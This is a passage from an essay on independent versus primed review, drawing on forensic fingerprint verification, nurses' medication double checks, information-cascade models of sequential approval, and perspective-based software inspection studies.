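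In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) argue that verifiers who know the first conclusion tend to reinforce errors instead of catching them, and that laboratories should abandon this kind of verification. They cite firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner worked blind. At that ratio, if verifiers who knew the first conclusion disagreed with 1% of conclusions, blind verifiers would disagree with nearly 5%.

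That large a difference is hard to explain unless knowing the first conclusion discourages disagreement or blind verifiers work on harder cases. But it doesn't show that the blind verifiers were right more often, because nobody knows the true answer in ordinary casework. Some of the extra disagreements may have exposed errors, while others may have been between an identification and an inconclusive result, where both conclusions could have been reasonable. Scurich and Albright also want more research on how well blind verification works. Their claim that open verification reinforces errors fits the false exclusions in Langenburg's pilot but not the false matches, all of which the open verifiers caught.

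### Linear sequential unmasking

Blind verification hides a colleague's opinion, but the known print can also influence how an examiner reads the latent one. *A biased opinion* reviews two studies that found this in experts. In one, examiners recorded fewer features in a latent print when a comparison print was beside it. In the other, both the presence of a comparison print and knowledge of other examiners' decisions affected whether experts judged a latent print good enough to use.

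Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners receive information. The examiner studies the latent print alone and records its features before seeing the known print. Other information that might be useful comes later, and the examiner keeps the earlier record and notes any changes to it.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended a similar step after the Mayfield error. Examiners would record the latent print's features before the detailed comparison and give less weight to any they noticed only after seeing the known print. In Mayfield's case, that would have drawn attention to the five features that Green hadn't marked before the search.

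Writing down every feature of a latent print before every database search would waste time, because most searches don't lead to an identification. The investigators suggested that examiners could first glance through the candidates. If one looked promising, they would put it aside and finish recording the latent print before comparing the two closely. This saves a lot of work but weakens the protection, because the examiner has already seen the print that might influence the record.

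The second examiner can record a conclusion before seeing the first examiner's notes. Researchers have also tested this arrangement with advice from AI systems. A director reviewing a policy paper could do the same by listing its doubtful references before opening the team leader's comments. The director would still benefit from the team leader's work, which isn't possible in a review that stays blind to the end.

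### What practitioners object to

Some examiners worry that blind verification withholds information they need, and the surface and development method can indeed change how a print looks. After the Mayfield error, two FBI unit chiefs insisted that they would have avoided it if they had been able to examine the bag itself. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General wasn't persuaded, partly because the FBI hadn't considered the bag necessary when it made the identification. A verifier can still learn about a bag's surface without learning what a colleague concluded, as the Army laboratory's procedure shows.

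Another objection is that many of the experiments tested students, who may be easier to influence than professionals. The results of Langenburg and colleagues support this, so student experiments probably exaggerate how much a verdict influences an expert. But the specialists in that study were still influenced. Hall and Player studied 70 experts and found no clear sign that the seriousness of a crime affected their decisions, though critics replied that some experts might not have noticed the crime information or might have discussed the test with one another.

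*A biased opinion* tried to address the objection by training 48 students with commentaries from experts, then giving each of them 72 pairs of prints along with invented DNA results. The DNA results influenced the students more when they had only two seconds to view each pair. Misleading results reduced accuracy when the students were otherwise doing well, and correct results improved it when they were doing badly. No laboratory works at that speed, but the result suggests that hurried reviewers will rely more on outside information, whether or not it's right. Busy laboratories may therefore benefit most from blind verification, though they may also have the least time to do it.

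The extra work is the hardest objection to answer, since nobody has published a proper comparison of that work with the errors it prevents. Even keeping better records takes time, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General warned that the FBI couldn't introduce its new documentation rules without hiring many more examiners or taking fewer cases.

A laboratory can limit the extra work by saving the strictest checks for the riskiest conclusions. The investigators suggested a second independent verification when the only evidence linking a person to a case is one latent print from a database search. Mayfield's was one of the very few cases that fit that description. An office could similarly require a blind second review only when a paper's main recommendation depends on a single source found by an automated search.

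## Double checks of medicines on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, and their written rules often say that the two must check independently. In practice, the first nurse often says the result aloud to the second. When researchers watched nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney, the two nurses checked independently for about one in a hundred of the doses that required it.

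### Working out the dose or hearing it

In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose from the patient's chart and the drug label without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed double check, the first nurse shares all or part of the answer beforehand.

Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and a doctor orders 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 60 mg. The vial contains 25 mg per millilitre, so the right volume is 60 ÷ 25, or 2.4 mL. The first nurse swaps the digits and draws up 4.2 mL, which is 105 mg.

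If the first nurse holds out the syringe and says "4.2 mL, can you check it?", the second nurse may see 4.2 mL in the syringe and agree. A second nurse who first calculates the dose from the chart gets 2.4 mL and notices the difference. A check made after hearing the answer can still catch some mistakes, such as a syringe that doesn't hold the announced amount, and a careful nurse can still redo the calculation.

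Suppose someone weighed the child in pounds and entered 12 as kilograms. The child weighs 5.4 kg and needs about 1.1 mL, but both nurses calculate 2.4 mL from the chart. Working independently doesn't protect them from this shared blind spot. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, makes the same distinction in *Independent Double Checks* (2019). Two people rarely make the same arithmetic mistake, but a badly designed label can mislead both.

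The order itself can also be wrong. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who needed 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer confirmed that everything matched. She thought the dose looked wrong only after giving the insulin, but still in time to treat the patient. A second nurse who compared the syringe with the order would have found nothing wrong either.

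*What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources. It distinguishes checking from deciding whether a dose makes sense for a patient, which takes critical thinking. Hospitals often call both double checking.

### What nurses did in Sydney

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses at the Sydney hospital as they gave 5,140 doses in 2016. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how any double check went, but they couldn't see the patients' charts. Later, a reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the records with the charts to find errors.

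Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 94% of these in some way, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In the rest, one nurse primed the other on at least one step. Counting signatures would therefore have overstated how well nurses followed the policy.

Unclear instructions don't easily explain this, because the policy stressed independence, set out the procedure step by step and included a flow chart. Some nurses may not have read it, though. The policy also had the second nurse check in the presence of the first, so independence depended on neither nurse mentioning the answer.

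Westbrook and colleagues counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except wrong timing, and a single dose could have several errors. The observers therefore found many errors, most of them minor.

| Hospital policy on the dose | Errors per 100 doses with a double check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete double check |
|---|---|---|
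| Double check required | 72 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 29 | 37 |

Where policy required a double check, doing one made no clear difference to the error rate. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses went without a complete double check, and nurses may have skipped it when a dose seemed easy, so primed checks could still have a modest benefit. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work better.

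The optional checks had a better result. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%). All but seven of these checks were primed, so a second check may help even when the second nurse has already heard the answer.

Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for an optional check. They may have asked when they were unsure, which would give the second nurse a real question to answer. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, which the adjustments can't rule out. If the first explanation is right, a team leader who asks a director about one doubtful reference will get more help than one who asks the director to countersign every paper.

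### How independent checks turn into agreement

In *Double checking medicines* (2008), Armitage reviewed 991 reports of drug errors and interviewed 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England. Most of them talked at length about double checking and thought staff did it inconsistently. Four explanations recurred: people deferred to authority, felt less responsible because someone else was also checking, went through the steps automatically, and lacked time. Some of the reported errors had got past a double check, but the hospital didn't seem to examine how the check had failed when it followed them up.

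Keeping the first nurse's answer secret would deal with only part of this, because a junior nurse who gets a different answer from a senior one still has to say so. In another column, Patient Safety Solutions suggests that doing the two checks in different places and at different times could, in theory, hide who did the first one, but doubts that this is realistic with so few staff on a ward.

In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse hindered double-checking. Nurses were also less likely to double-check when they thought the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode-based audits improved compliance in some studies, but few researchers had evaluated them well.

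Nurses may also skip the part of the check that takes the most work. At a British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking rule at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% of the time for the dose calculation, where an independent answer would help most. Checking was even less thorough in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation with opioids. Half the participants, who included nurses and doctors, carried out at most one of the seven items in a double check.

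*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, requested in 2023. Of these policies, 63% required double checks to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do such a check or why independence matters. The researchers also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and only 4% thought that practice always followed policy. One officer described nurses asking "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

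Changing the question requires no extra resources, so it seems worth trying. But nurses at the Sydney hospital shared details even though the hospital had already told them not to. In an earlier survey of practitioners that ISMP cites, about three quarters preferred checking together, and only a quarter thought independence was essential. A hospital whose staff hold these views would have to persuade them that independent checks are useful, as well as telling them to check independently.

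### Trials with planted errors

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) put 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses through a simulation with two planted errors. One was a dose that the nurses had to recognize as wrong for the patient's weight, and the other was a vial of the wrong drug.

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check |
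|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Pairs of nurses who double-checked did well at catching the wrong drug, which they could spot by reading a label, but two thirds of them missed the wrong dose. People in the simulated rail task described earlier were similarly better at matching information than at analysing it. In some pairs, the second nurse hurried the first or reassured them when they were right to worry, so a poor second check can do more harm than no second check.

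The trial was small, and the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance. The double-check group also used insulin, while the other group used the sedative midazolam. Nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not a double check is required, so the second person may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed this trial and 12 other studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. They rated only three of the 13 studies good, and one of those measured only whether nurses did the checks. In another, from Finland, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check, but nurses hadn't been randomly assigned to do one. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether or how they distinguished independent checks from primed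 ones.

One trial of insulin injections shows how easily a study can overstate the benefit of double checking. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for errors in the single-check group. The apparent benefit was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

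In PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP objected to the review's pessimism, pointing out that both good studies of effectiveness had favoured double checks. The results did favour them, but a trial with 43 pairs and only two planted errors can't establish much. ISMP had also claimed that independent double checks can find up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. The 95% comes from studies of pharmacy work. In the studies of nurses that ISMP lists, double checks found between 15% and 100% of errors, depending on the kind of error and the checklist.

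A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested independent checks directly and gave each pair of nurses many more errors to find. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, worked through two-hour simulations with hidden errors. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks.

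If two nurses each found 66.3% and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 89%. The actual gain suggests that the second nurse found only about a third of what the first had missed, assuming that the first did as well as a nurse working alone. Blind second readers in the Dutch screening programme found almost the same share of what the first readers had missed. The trial didn't include primed double checks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from independence rather than from having a second person.

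The benefit also depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience found 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks. Less experienced nurses found 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The experienced nurses gained more partly because they had found fewer errors than the less experienced nurses with single checks.

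Less experienced nurses found about 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Cymek's first inspectors didn't slacken in this way, even though they also knew someone would check after them. Hiding answers evidently doesn't guarantee the first person will work as hard as someone without a backup. The independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

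### A few dangerous medicines or most of them

The main reason to limit double checks is the time they take from nurses. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that second nurses at the Sydney hospital spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. The estimate excludes the time spent finding a second nurse.

Patient Safety Solutions reports that Konwinski and colleagues compared independent double checks with single checks over nearly 38,000 doses of high-risk medicines in an American children's intensive care unit. Finding a second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average, and the computer stayed locked until that nurse signed. The double checks didn't reduce reported medication errors, deaths or the length of hospital stays. However, staff may not have reported every error, and barcode scanning may already have caught mistakes that a second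 nurse would otherwise have found.

ISMP strongly supports independent double checks, but in 2019 it recommended that hospitals use only a few, at the points where an error would be most dangerous. In its example, several people recalculate a cancer patient's body surface area, but nobody checks whether the chemotherapy is for the right day of treatment. More recently, Zhao and colleagues also advised hospitals to concentrate on higher-risk situations, and to provide enough staff for independent checks.

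Some evidence supports double-checking ordinary medicines too. An Australian trial from 1992, which Koyama and colleagues rated as fair, covered 129,234 doses of mostly routine medicines on three wards for older patients. Nurses made 2.1 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 3.0 with single checks. The researchers estimated that single checks would save 17 hours of work per 1,000 doses, so double checks took about 20 extra hours for each recorded error avoided. The true figure was probably lower, because the researchers relied partly on incident reports and so missed some errors.

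*Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey, covered 89 Italian units. Of the 35 that double-checked only high-alert drugs (those most likely to cause serious harm after a mistake), 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with eight of the 30 that double-checked every drug and nine of the 24 with no second check. The first two figures appear to favour checking every drug, but the third is hard to explain if checking fewer drugs causes more errors. Units with frequent errors may have introduced checks for dangerous drugs because of those errors, or units with such checks may be better at noticing errors.

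A hospital can require independent checks for a short list of dangerous medicines and let nurses ask for a second opinion on anything else. Nurses at the American unit kept that option after it switched to single checks. I find this policy more convincing than either a general requirement or a ban on routine double checks, mainly because the optional checks in Sydney were associated with fewer errors. However, it depends on nurses recognising when they need help, and a nurse who confidently misreads a label won't ask for it.

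Hospitals also use double checks to stop staff from stealing controlled drugs such as opioids, and all 82 English policies required them for at least some of these drugs. Having a second nurse watch the first draw up the drug may be enough to prevent theft. But checking that the dose is right takes a separate calculation, and a witness's signature doesn't show that anyone has done one.

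## Chains of judgements in which each person sees the last

A double check on a hospital ward involves two nurses, but an office may ask five or six people to sign the same paper, and the last can see all the earlier signatures. Economists have shown that people in a long chain like this can make the same mistake even if everyone reads carefully, nobody defers out of politeness, and each person wants only to get the answer right.

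### Two approvals and a doubt

An information cascade starts when a person does best by following earlier decisions, whatever their own evidence suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed the idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) to explain why groups settle on the same behaviour so quickly and then sometimes abandon it.

Suppose a policy paper is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Reviewers read it one at a time, and each forms an impression that is right two times in three. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

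The team leader goes first and follows their own impression. If the team leader approves and the director's impression is also good, the director approves. If the director's impression is bad, the two impressions cancel out. We assume that a reviewer in this position follows their own impression, so the director rejects the paper. In both cases, the director's verdict reveals the director's own impression.

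Suppose both have approved the paper, and a legal adviser then reads it and has doubts. Each impression is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the two approvals put the odds that the paper is sound at 2 × 2, or four to one. The adviser's doubt halves those odds to two to one. The paper is still probably sound, so the adviser should approve it.

The adviser would also have approved after a good impression, so the third signature adds no information for the next person. The fourth reviewer therefore faces the same odds of four to one and should also approve. The same applies to everyone after that, so ten approvals in a row are no better evidence than the first two.

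It is reasonable for the adviser to follow the earlier verdicts, because taking them into account raises the adviser's accuracy from 67% to 74%. The later reviewers are worse off, because they never learn that the adviser had doubts.

### How often the chain is right

The first two reviewers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two reviewers start afresh. A correct cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, and a long chain ends up right 80% of the time. If each impression is right with probability p, the general formula is

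p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²).

The alternative is to have everyone judge independently and go with the majority.

| Number of reviewers | Last verdict in an open chain is right | Majority of independent reviewers is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% |
| 7 | 79% | 83% |
| 11 | 80% | 88% |

With 101 independent reviewers, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time, while the open chain would still be right 80% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem describes how the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. Mann (2023) points out in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* that when people sensibly learn from one another's choices, those choices become correlated, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

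With three reviewers, the two methods do equally well. The third person in the chain follows the first two if they agree and casts the deciding vote if they don't, so the result is the same as a majority vote. In theory, then, an office that requires two or three signatures has little reason to avoid open review, though the theory also suggests that a sixth reviewer in an open chain would add little.

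Most offices don't take a majority vote, though. If any reviewer can send the paper back, a faulty paper has a 1/9 (11%) chance of getting past the first two reviewers, and everyone after them approves it, so adding more reviewers doesn't lower that chance. Three blind reviewers who each followed their own impression would pass only 4% of faulty papers, but they would also pass only 30% of sound ones, compared with 44% in the open chain.

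### What the result depends on

In this example, the reviewers are equally accurate, know how accurate the others are, and form their impressions independently. They reason perfectly about what they can infer from each verdict. Wrongly approving a paper is as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

The chain's accuracy depends on what reviewers do when torn between their own view and the previous verdict. In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a torn person tosses a coin. The second verdict then reveals less about that reviewer's own view, and a long chain is right only 71% of the time. If torn reviewers always deferred to the person before them, everyone would copy the team leader and the chain would be right 67% of the time, no better than one reviewer alone. A director who sticks to their own view in a close case therefore helps later reviewers.

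For the same reason, the order of the reviewers matters when some are more accurate than others. Every later reviewer should defer to the first if the first is even slightly more accurate than the rest, but if the first is slightly less accurate, the second should use their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best to start with the least accurate person and end with the most accurate, who can also break a mistaken cascade. In the example, a late reviewer whose impressions are right more than 80% of the time should reject a paper that looks faulty, however many people have approved it.

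The chain loses accuracy because reviewers pass on their verdicts without the evidence behind them. If each reviewer also passed on their own impression, the eleventh could count all eleven impressions and would be right 88% of the time, as often as the independent majority. The eleventh would do equally well if the first ten had worked blind and their verdicts were then revealed. An office can therefore guard against cascades either by hiding the early verdicts for a while or by having reviewers write down their doubts even when they approve. For example, the legal adviser might sign the paper but note that the third reference looks odd.

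Equal starting odds are unrealistic for most offices. If nine papers in ten are sound, the odds are nine to one that a given paper is sound before anyone reads it, and one bad impression lowers them only to four and a half to one. Even the first reviewer should then approve every paper, unless releasing a faulty one does more than four and a half times as much harm as stopping a sound one.

Cascades are also easy to break, because little evidence supports them. If someone circulates new evidence against the paper that is as strong as a single reviewer's impression, the odds in the paper's favor fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next reviewer with doubts then sees even odds and rejects the paper.

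Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that cascades helped to spread surgical fashions such as routine tonsil removal. In England in 1938, the rate of the operation was half the national rate in some regions and three times the national rate in others, with no apparent cause except local medical opinion. These differences fit a cascade, but they could also have arisen because doctors in a region had trained under the same teachers. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that it may be wise not to tell a second doctor the first doctor's opinion.

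### Cascades in experiments

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with a guessing game. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then publicly predicted which urn it came from, and was paid for being right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early predictions made it rational to follow them.

Participants in the game had nothing to read and no way to examine the evidence more closely, so social loafing can't explain why they followed one another. The game shows that people do draw the inference the theory describes, but the researchers supplied the conditions for it, including exact knowledge of how reliable each person's information was. People in an office don't have that knowledge about a colleague's impression.

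A 2020 news item from the European University Institute, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, describes the experiment in Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes was larger or which of two paintings was a Van Gogh. People answered in sequence, and in one condition they could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer.

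The main analysis covered the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. Over eight sessions, the majority was right on 179 of 200 occasions (about 90%) when people answered independently and on 160 of 200 (80%) when they could see the earlier answers. The independent majorities did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth. Both percentages are close to those for eleven reviewers in the table, but the match is partly luck because the questions varied in difficulty.

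Seeing the earlier answers nevertheless made individuals more accurate. The example of the eleven reviewers shows how both can be true. Averaged over all eleven positions, a reviewer in the open chain is right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for one working alone. But reviewers in the open chain tend to be wrong together. When reviewers work independently, usually only a few are wrong and the majority outvotes them, whereas in a wrong cascade nearly everyone is wrong. A manager who scored each reviewer separately would miss this and conclude that open review was working well.

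In a second experiment, online groups of up to 100 people eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on difficult questions showed no sign of correcting themselves. Frey and van de Rijt's mathematical model predicts this. When people influence one another only weakly, a long sequence can settle only on a correct majority. With stronger influence, it can also settle on a wrong one, and less influence is needed for this when the question is harder.

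The results were different for the few questions that most people got wrong on their own. In the groups of 100, the majority was right 30% of the time when people could see earlier answers and 9% when they couldn't. The laboratory groups showed a similar but less certain pattern, and the online groups of 15 showed no difference. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few correct early votes may have led others to notice what mattered. They designed the experiments for easier questions, so this is weak evidence, but it is relevant to errors that most reviewers would miss. If most readers would accept a plausible false reference, a majority of readers working independently will reliably accept it. Letting readers see earlier judgements at least gives one early reader who notices the error a chance to change the others' minds.

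### Correcting the last person's estimate

The best evidence for open sequences comes from research on how people write Wikipedia articles and draw online maps. Each contributor sees the latest version and either changes it or leaves it alone, instead of voting. In *Sequential collaboration*, Mayer and Heck (2022) tested whether this works as well as averaging independent answers. Averaging is usually hard to improve on because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel.

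In the first experiment, 303 German students answered 65 hard questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Some answered alone. Others worked in chains of four, where each person after the first saw the latest answer and could keep it or type a new one. They didn't know their place in the chain or how many people had already kept or changed the answer. The second experiment used chains of six. In the third, people in chains of four placed 57 European cities on maps.

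Answers became more accurate along the chain in all three experiments. Mayer (2022) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds*, that the last answer was closer to the truth than the average of an equally large independent group in two of the three. The two methods performed about equally well when the researchers combined the answers in other ways, so the cautious conclusion is that the chain did as well as averaging.

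That result is still striking, because anchoring could have kept each chain close to a bad first guess. The chain's advantage was largest for the cities, where it brought estimates about 7 pixels closer to the right place than simple averaging did. But a statistical method that gave more weight to better-informed people brought independent estimates about 12 pixels closer. An office that can tell which reviewers know most about a figure might therefore do better with blind estimates.

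The chains seem to work because people who know more make more changes. In a follow-up, Mayer and her colleagues tested how well people could place 17 cities, then showed them 40 others that were either in the right place or 40, 80 or 120 pixels away. Better-informed people changed the positions more often and improved them more, especially when the positions were badly wrong. However, they also moved correctly placed cities more often than less informed people did.

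The researchers then created experts by teaching some people to estimate the number of dots in a picture quickly by dividing it into nine squares, counting the dots in one and multiplying by nine. In chains of two, the answers improved most when an expert followed a novice, and novices who followed experts made the answers worse. Chains did better the more experts they had and the later the experts came. Under the cascade model, the best person should also go last, though for a different reason. Both results support the usual practice of sending a paper from a junior official to a senior one, if the senior official knows more about the subject.

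Mayer, Heck and Kimmerle (2025), in *Opting out in computer-supported sequential collaboration*, ran two experiments on whether letting people keep the previous answer improves accuracy. Judgements were most accurate when people had that option, less accurate when they saw the previous answer but had to give their own, and least accurate when they worked independently. The experiments compared single judgements, though, and one independent judgement is much easier to beat than the average of four.

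*Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) summarises earlier research on estimates as also supporting a simple routine in which people first answer alone and then discuss their answers as equals. In Mayer and Heck's chains, only the first person answered independently, but the chains still did well.

### Approving a paper and editing it

A chain of voters can get stuck at 80% while a chain of editors keeps improving, largely because an edit carries more information than a vote. If the team leader's draft puts the cost of a programme at £40 million and the director thinks it is nearer £60 million, the director can change it to £50 million, which reflects what both of them know. A signature would only record the director's approval. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the right one.

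In Mayer and Heck's experiments, people who passed, leaving an answer unchanged, added nothing to the next person's confidence, because nobody could see how many others had done the same. An approval form also differs in this respect, because a director with no opinion about the references still has to sign, and the next reader may take the signature to mean that the references are fine.

An approval chain with tracked changes is partly a chain of editors. Unlike blind parallel review, it doesn't require someone to merge two separately edited copies. But the experiments asked for a separate decision on every question, while a director makes one decision about a whole paper. The answers in the experiments also nearly always needed correcting. On the median question in the first experiment, only about one person in 200 knew the exact answer. By contrast, in a paper with sixty references, one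 of them false, a reader who leaves every reference unchanged will be right 59 times.

A false reference can't be improved gradually either, because the article it cites doesn't exist. A director who corrects the year only makes the reference look more convincing.

The cascade model doesn't fit the false reference well either, because each reviewer in the model has only a fixed and rather weak impression. A director who searches for the article and can't find it has much stronger evidence, and should object no matter how many people have signed. Cascades are a bigger danger for questions that nobody can look up, such as whether the paper's main argument is convincing, because each reader has only an impression to weigh against the earlier signatures.

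An office could give reviewers the same freedom to pass by letting them sign for only the parts they have checked. The director might approve the argument and the budget but mark the references as unchecked. Every reviewer might skip the references, since looking up sixty of them is dull, but before the paper went out, the form would show that nobody had checked them.

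## Different checking duties for each reviewer in software inspection and auditing

A form on which reviewers sign only for what they have checked can show that nobody looked up the references, but only after everyone has finished. An office can avoid this late discovery by deciding in advance on a different kind of fault or question for each reviewer to check. For example, the team leader might look up all sixty references while the director judges whether the evidence supports the recommendation.

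Software researchers have tested giving each reviewer a different duty in controlled experiments since the 1990s. Audit firms divide the work less formally, by passing each file up through several ranks of reviewers, who tend to notice different errors.

### One document read three ways

A requirements document describes what software must do. In a typical inspection, several people do a blind parallel review, each reading the document alone and listing its faults, and then meet to combine their lists.

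Readers in a software inspection often all have the same broad task of finding whatever is wrong. Some work without guidance, which researchers call ad hoc reading. Others use a checklist of questions, such as whether the document clearly defines every interface. Parnas and Weiss argued that inspections suffer when nobody has a specific responsibility, and proposed giving each reader a different purpose and a matching questionnaire.

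In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) tested one way to give reviewers different checking duties. Each person reads the document from the viewpoint of someone who will later depend on it, such as a user, a tester or a designer.

Suppose a cash machine's requirements include refusing very large withdrawals. The reader acting as tester tries to write a test for this and can't, because the requirements give no amount. The reader acting as designer sketches the main parts of the program and notices that none of them tracks how much a customer has already withdrawn that day. The reader acting as user drafts a page of the manual and finds nothing in the requirements about what the screen should show after a refusal.

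Each of the three reviewers has to produce something, which makes skimming harder. The tester also answers questions about each requirement, including whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result and whether a programmer could reasonably interpret the requirement differently.

An office could divide the review of a policy paper in a similar way. One reader could draft instructions for the staff who will carry out the policy, another could draft answers to questions the minister is likely to face, and a third could look up every source.

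### Readers with an assigned kind of fault

Teams can also divide duties by the kinds of fault that documents tend to contain. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tried this in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, with 48 graduate students in teams of three. In some teams, one member followed a procedure for finding inconsistent data types, another looked for incorrect functions, and the third looked for missing or ambiguous ones. In the other teams, all three members read without guidance or used the same checklist.

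Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Both groups read the requirements for a water-level monitor, which had 42 known faults, and for a car's cruise control, which had 26. The faults were in the original documents or arose when the documents were adapted for the experiment, and nobody planted any deliberately. Each person read for up to two hours before the team met.

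| Average share of faults found by a team | Unguided | Checklist | Assigned faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The teams with assigned faults did best in every row. Overall, student teams with assigned faults found 51% of the faults, compared with 35% for the other student teams. For professionals, the figures were 38% and 21%. The checklist did not help, and professionals who used it did worse than those with no guidance.

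The professional results come from only six teams, which carried out four inspections with assigned faults. Teams that started with assigned faults had to keep them for the second document, because people who had learned the procedures might have kept using them when asked to read unguided. Porter and Votta acknowledge that these teams may simply have been more able.

Although the assigned procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, the students who used them found more of their assigned faults than the other students did, and about as many of the rest. They still read the whole document and reported whatever they noticed. A team leader assigned to look up references should likewise report a wrong budget figure.

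The meetings after the reading stage added nothing on average. Teams of professionals found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time at the meeting, but failed to record another 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked reviewers out of some of these faults, and that reviewers may have forgotten others or been unable to reconstruct them. An office that uses a meeting to combine reviewers' comments should therefore collect their written lists first and require a written explanation for any item that is dropped.

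### Three viewpoints at NASA

Basili and colleagues tested the user, tester and designer viewpoints with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 others in 1995. On Monday, the developers read one general document and one NASA document in their usual way. On Wednesday, each learned one of the three viewpoints and used it to read two new documents. The general documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, and the NASA documents described flight software.

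Each reader worked alone. The researchers then grouped their results into every possible team of three, with one reader from each viewpoint, and counted a fault as found if any member had found it. They did the same for the usual method, using any three readers.

| Share of faults found by simulated teams | Usual method | Three viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, general documents | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA documents | 30% | 31% |
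| 1995, general documents | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA documents | 79% | 85% |

The two gains in 1995 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gain on the general documents in 1994 could be. The viewpoints made almost no difference to results on the NASA documents in 1994.

The teams could have improved mostly because each member found more faults, with the differences between their viewpoints adding only a little. On the general documents in 1995, individual readers found 32% of the faults with a viewpoint and 25% without one. For three independent readers, that improvement alone would raise the team's share from 57% to 69%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, compared with the 14 points that the simulated teams gained.

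Practice might also explain some of it. Everyone read two similar documents on the first day before using a viewpoint on the second, and no group read in the usual way on both days. Basili and colleagues accepted this weakness because developers' time was expensive and every volunteer had to receive some training.

The viewpoints helped least on documents the developers knew well. Several said they were tempted to go back to their usual method when reading the NASA documents, and the three viewpoints overlapped more on those documents than on the general ones. People with less experience seemed to follow the instructions more closely. One of them said, "I get confused trying to wear all the hats." A more experienced developer admitted going back to their usual habits. Years of experience in a role had little relation to how many faults a person found from that viewpoint.

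### Do the viewpoints find different faults?

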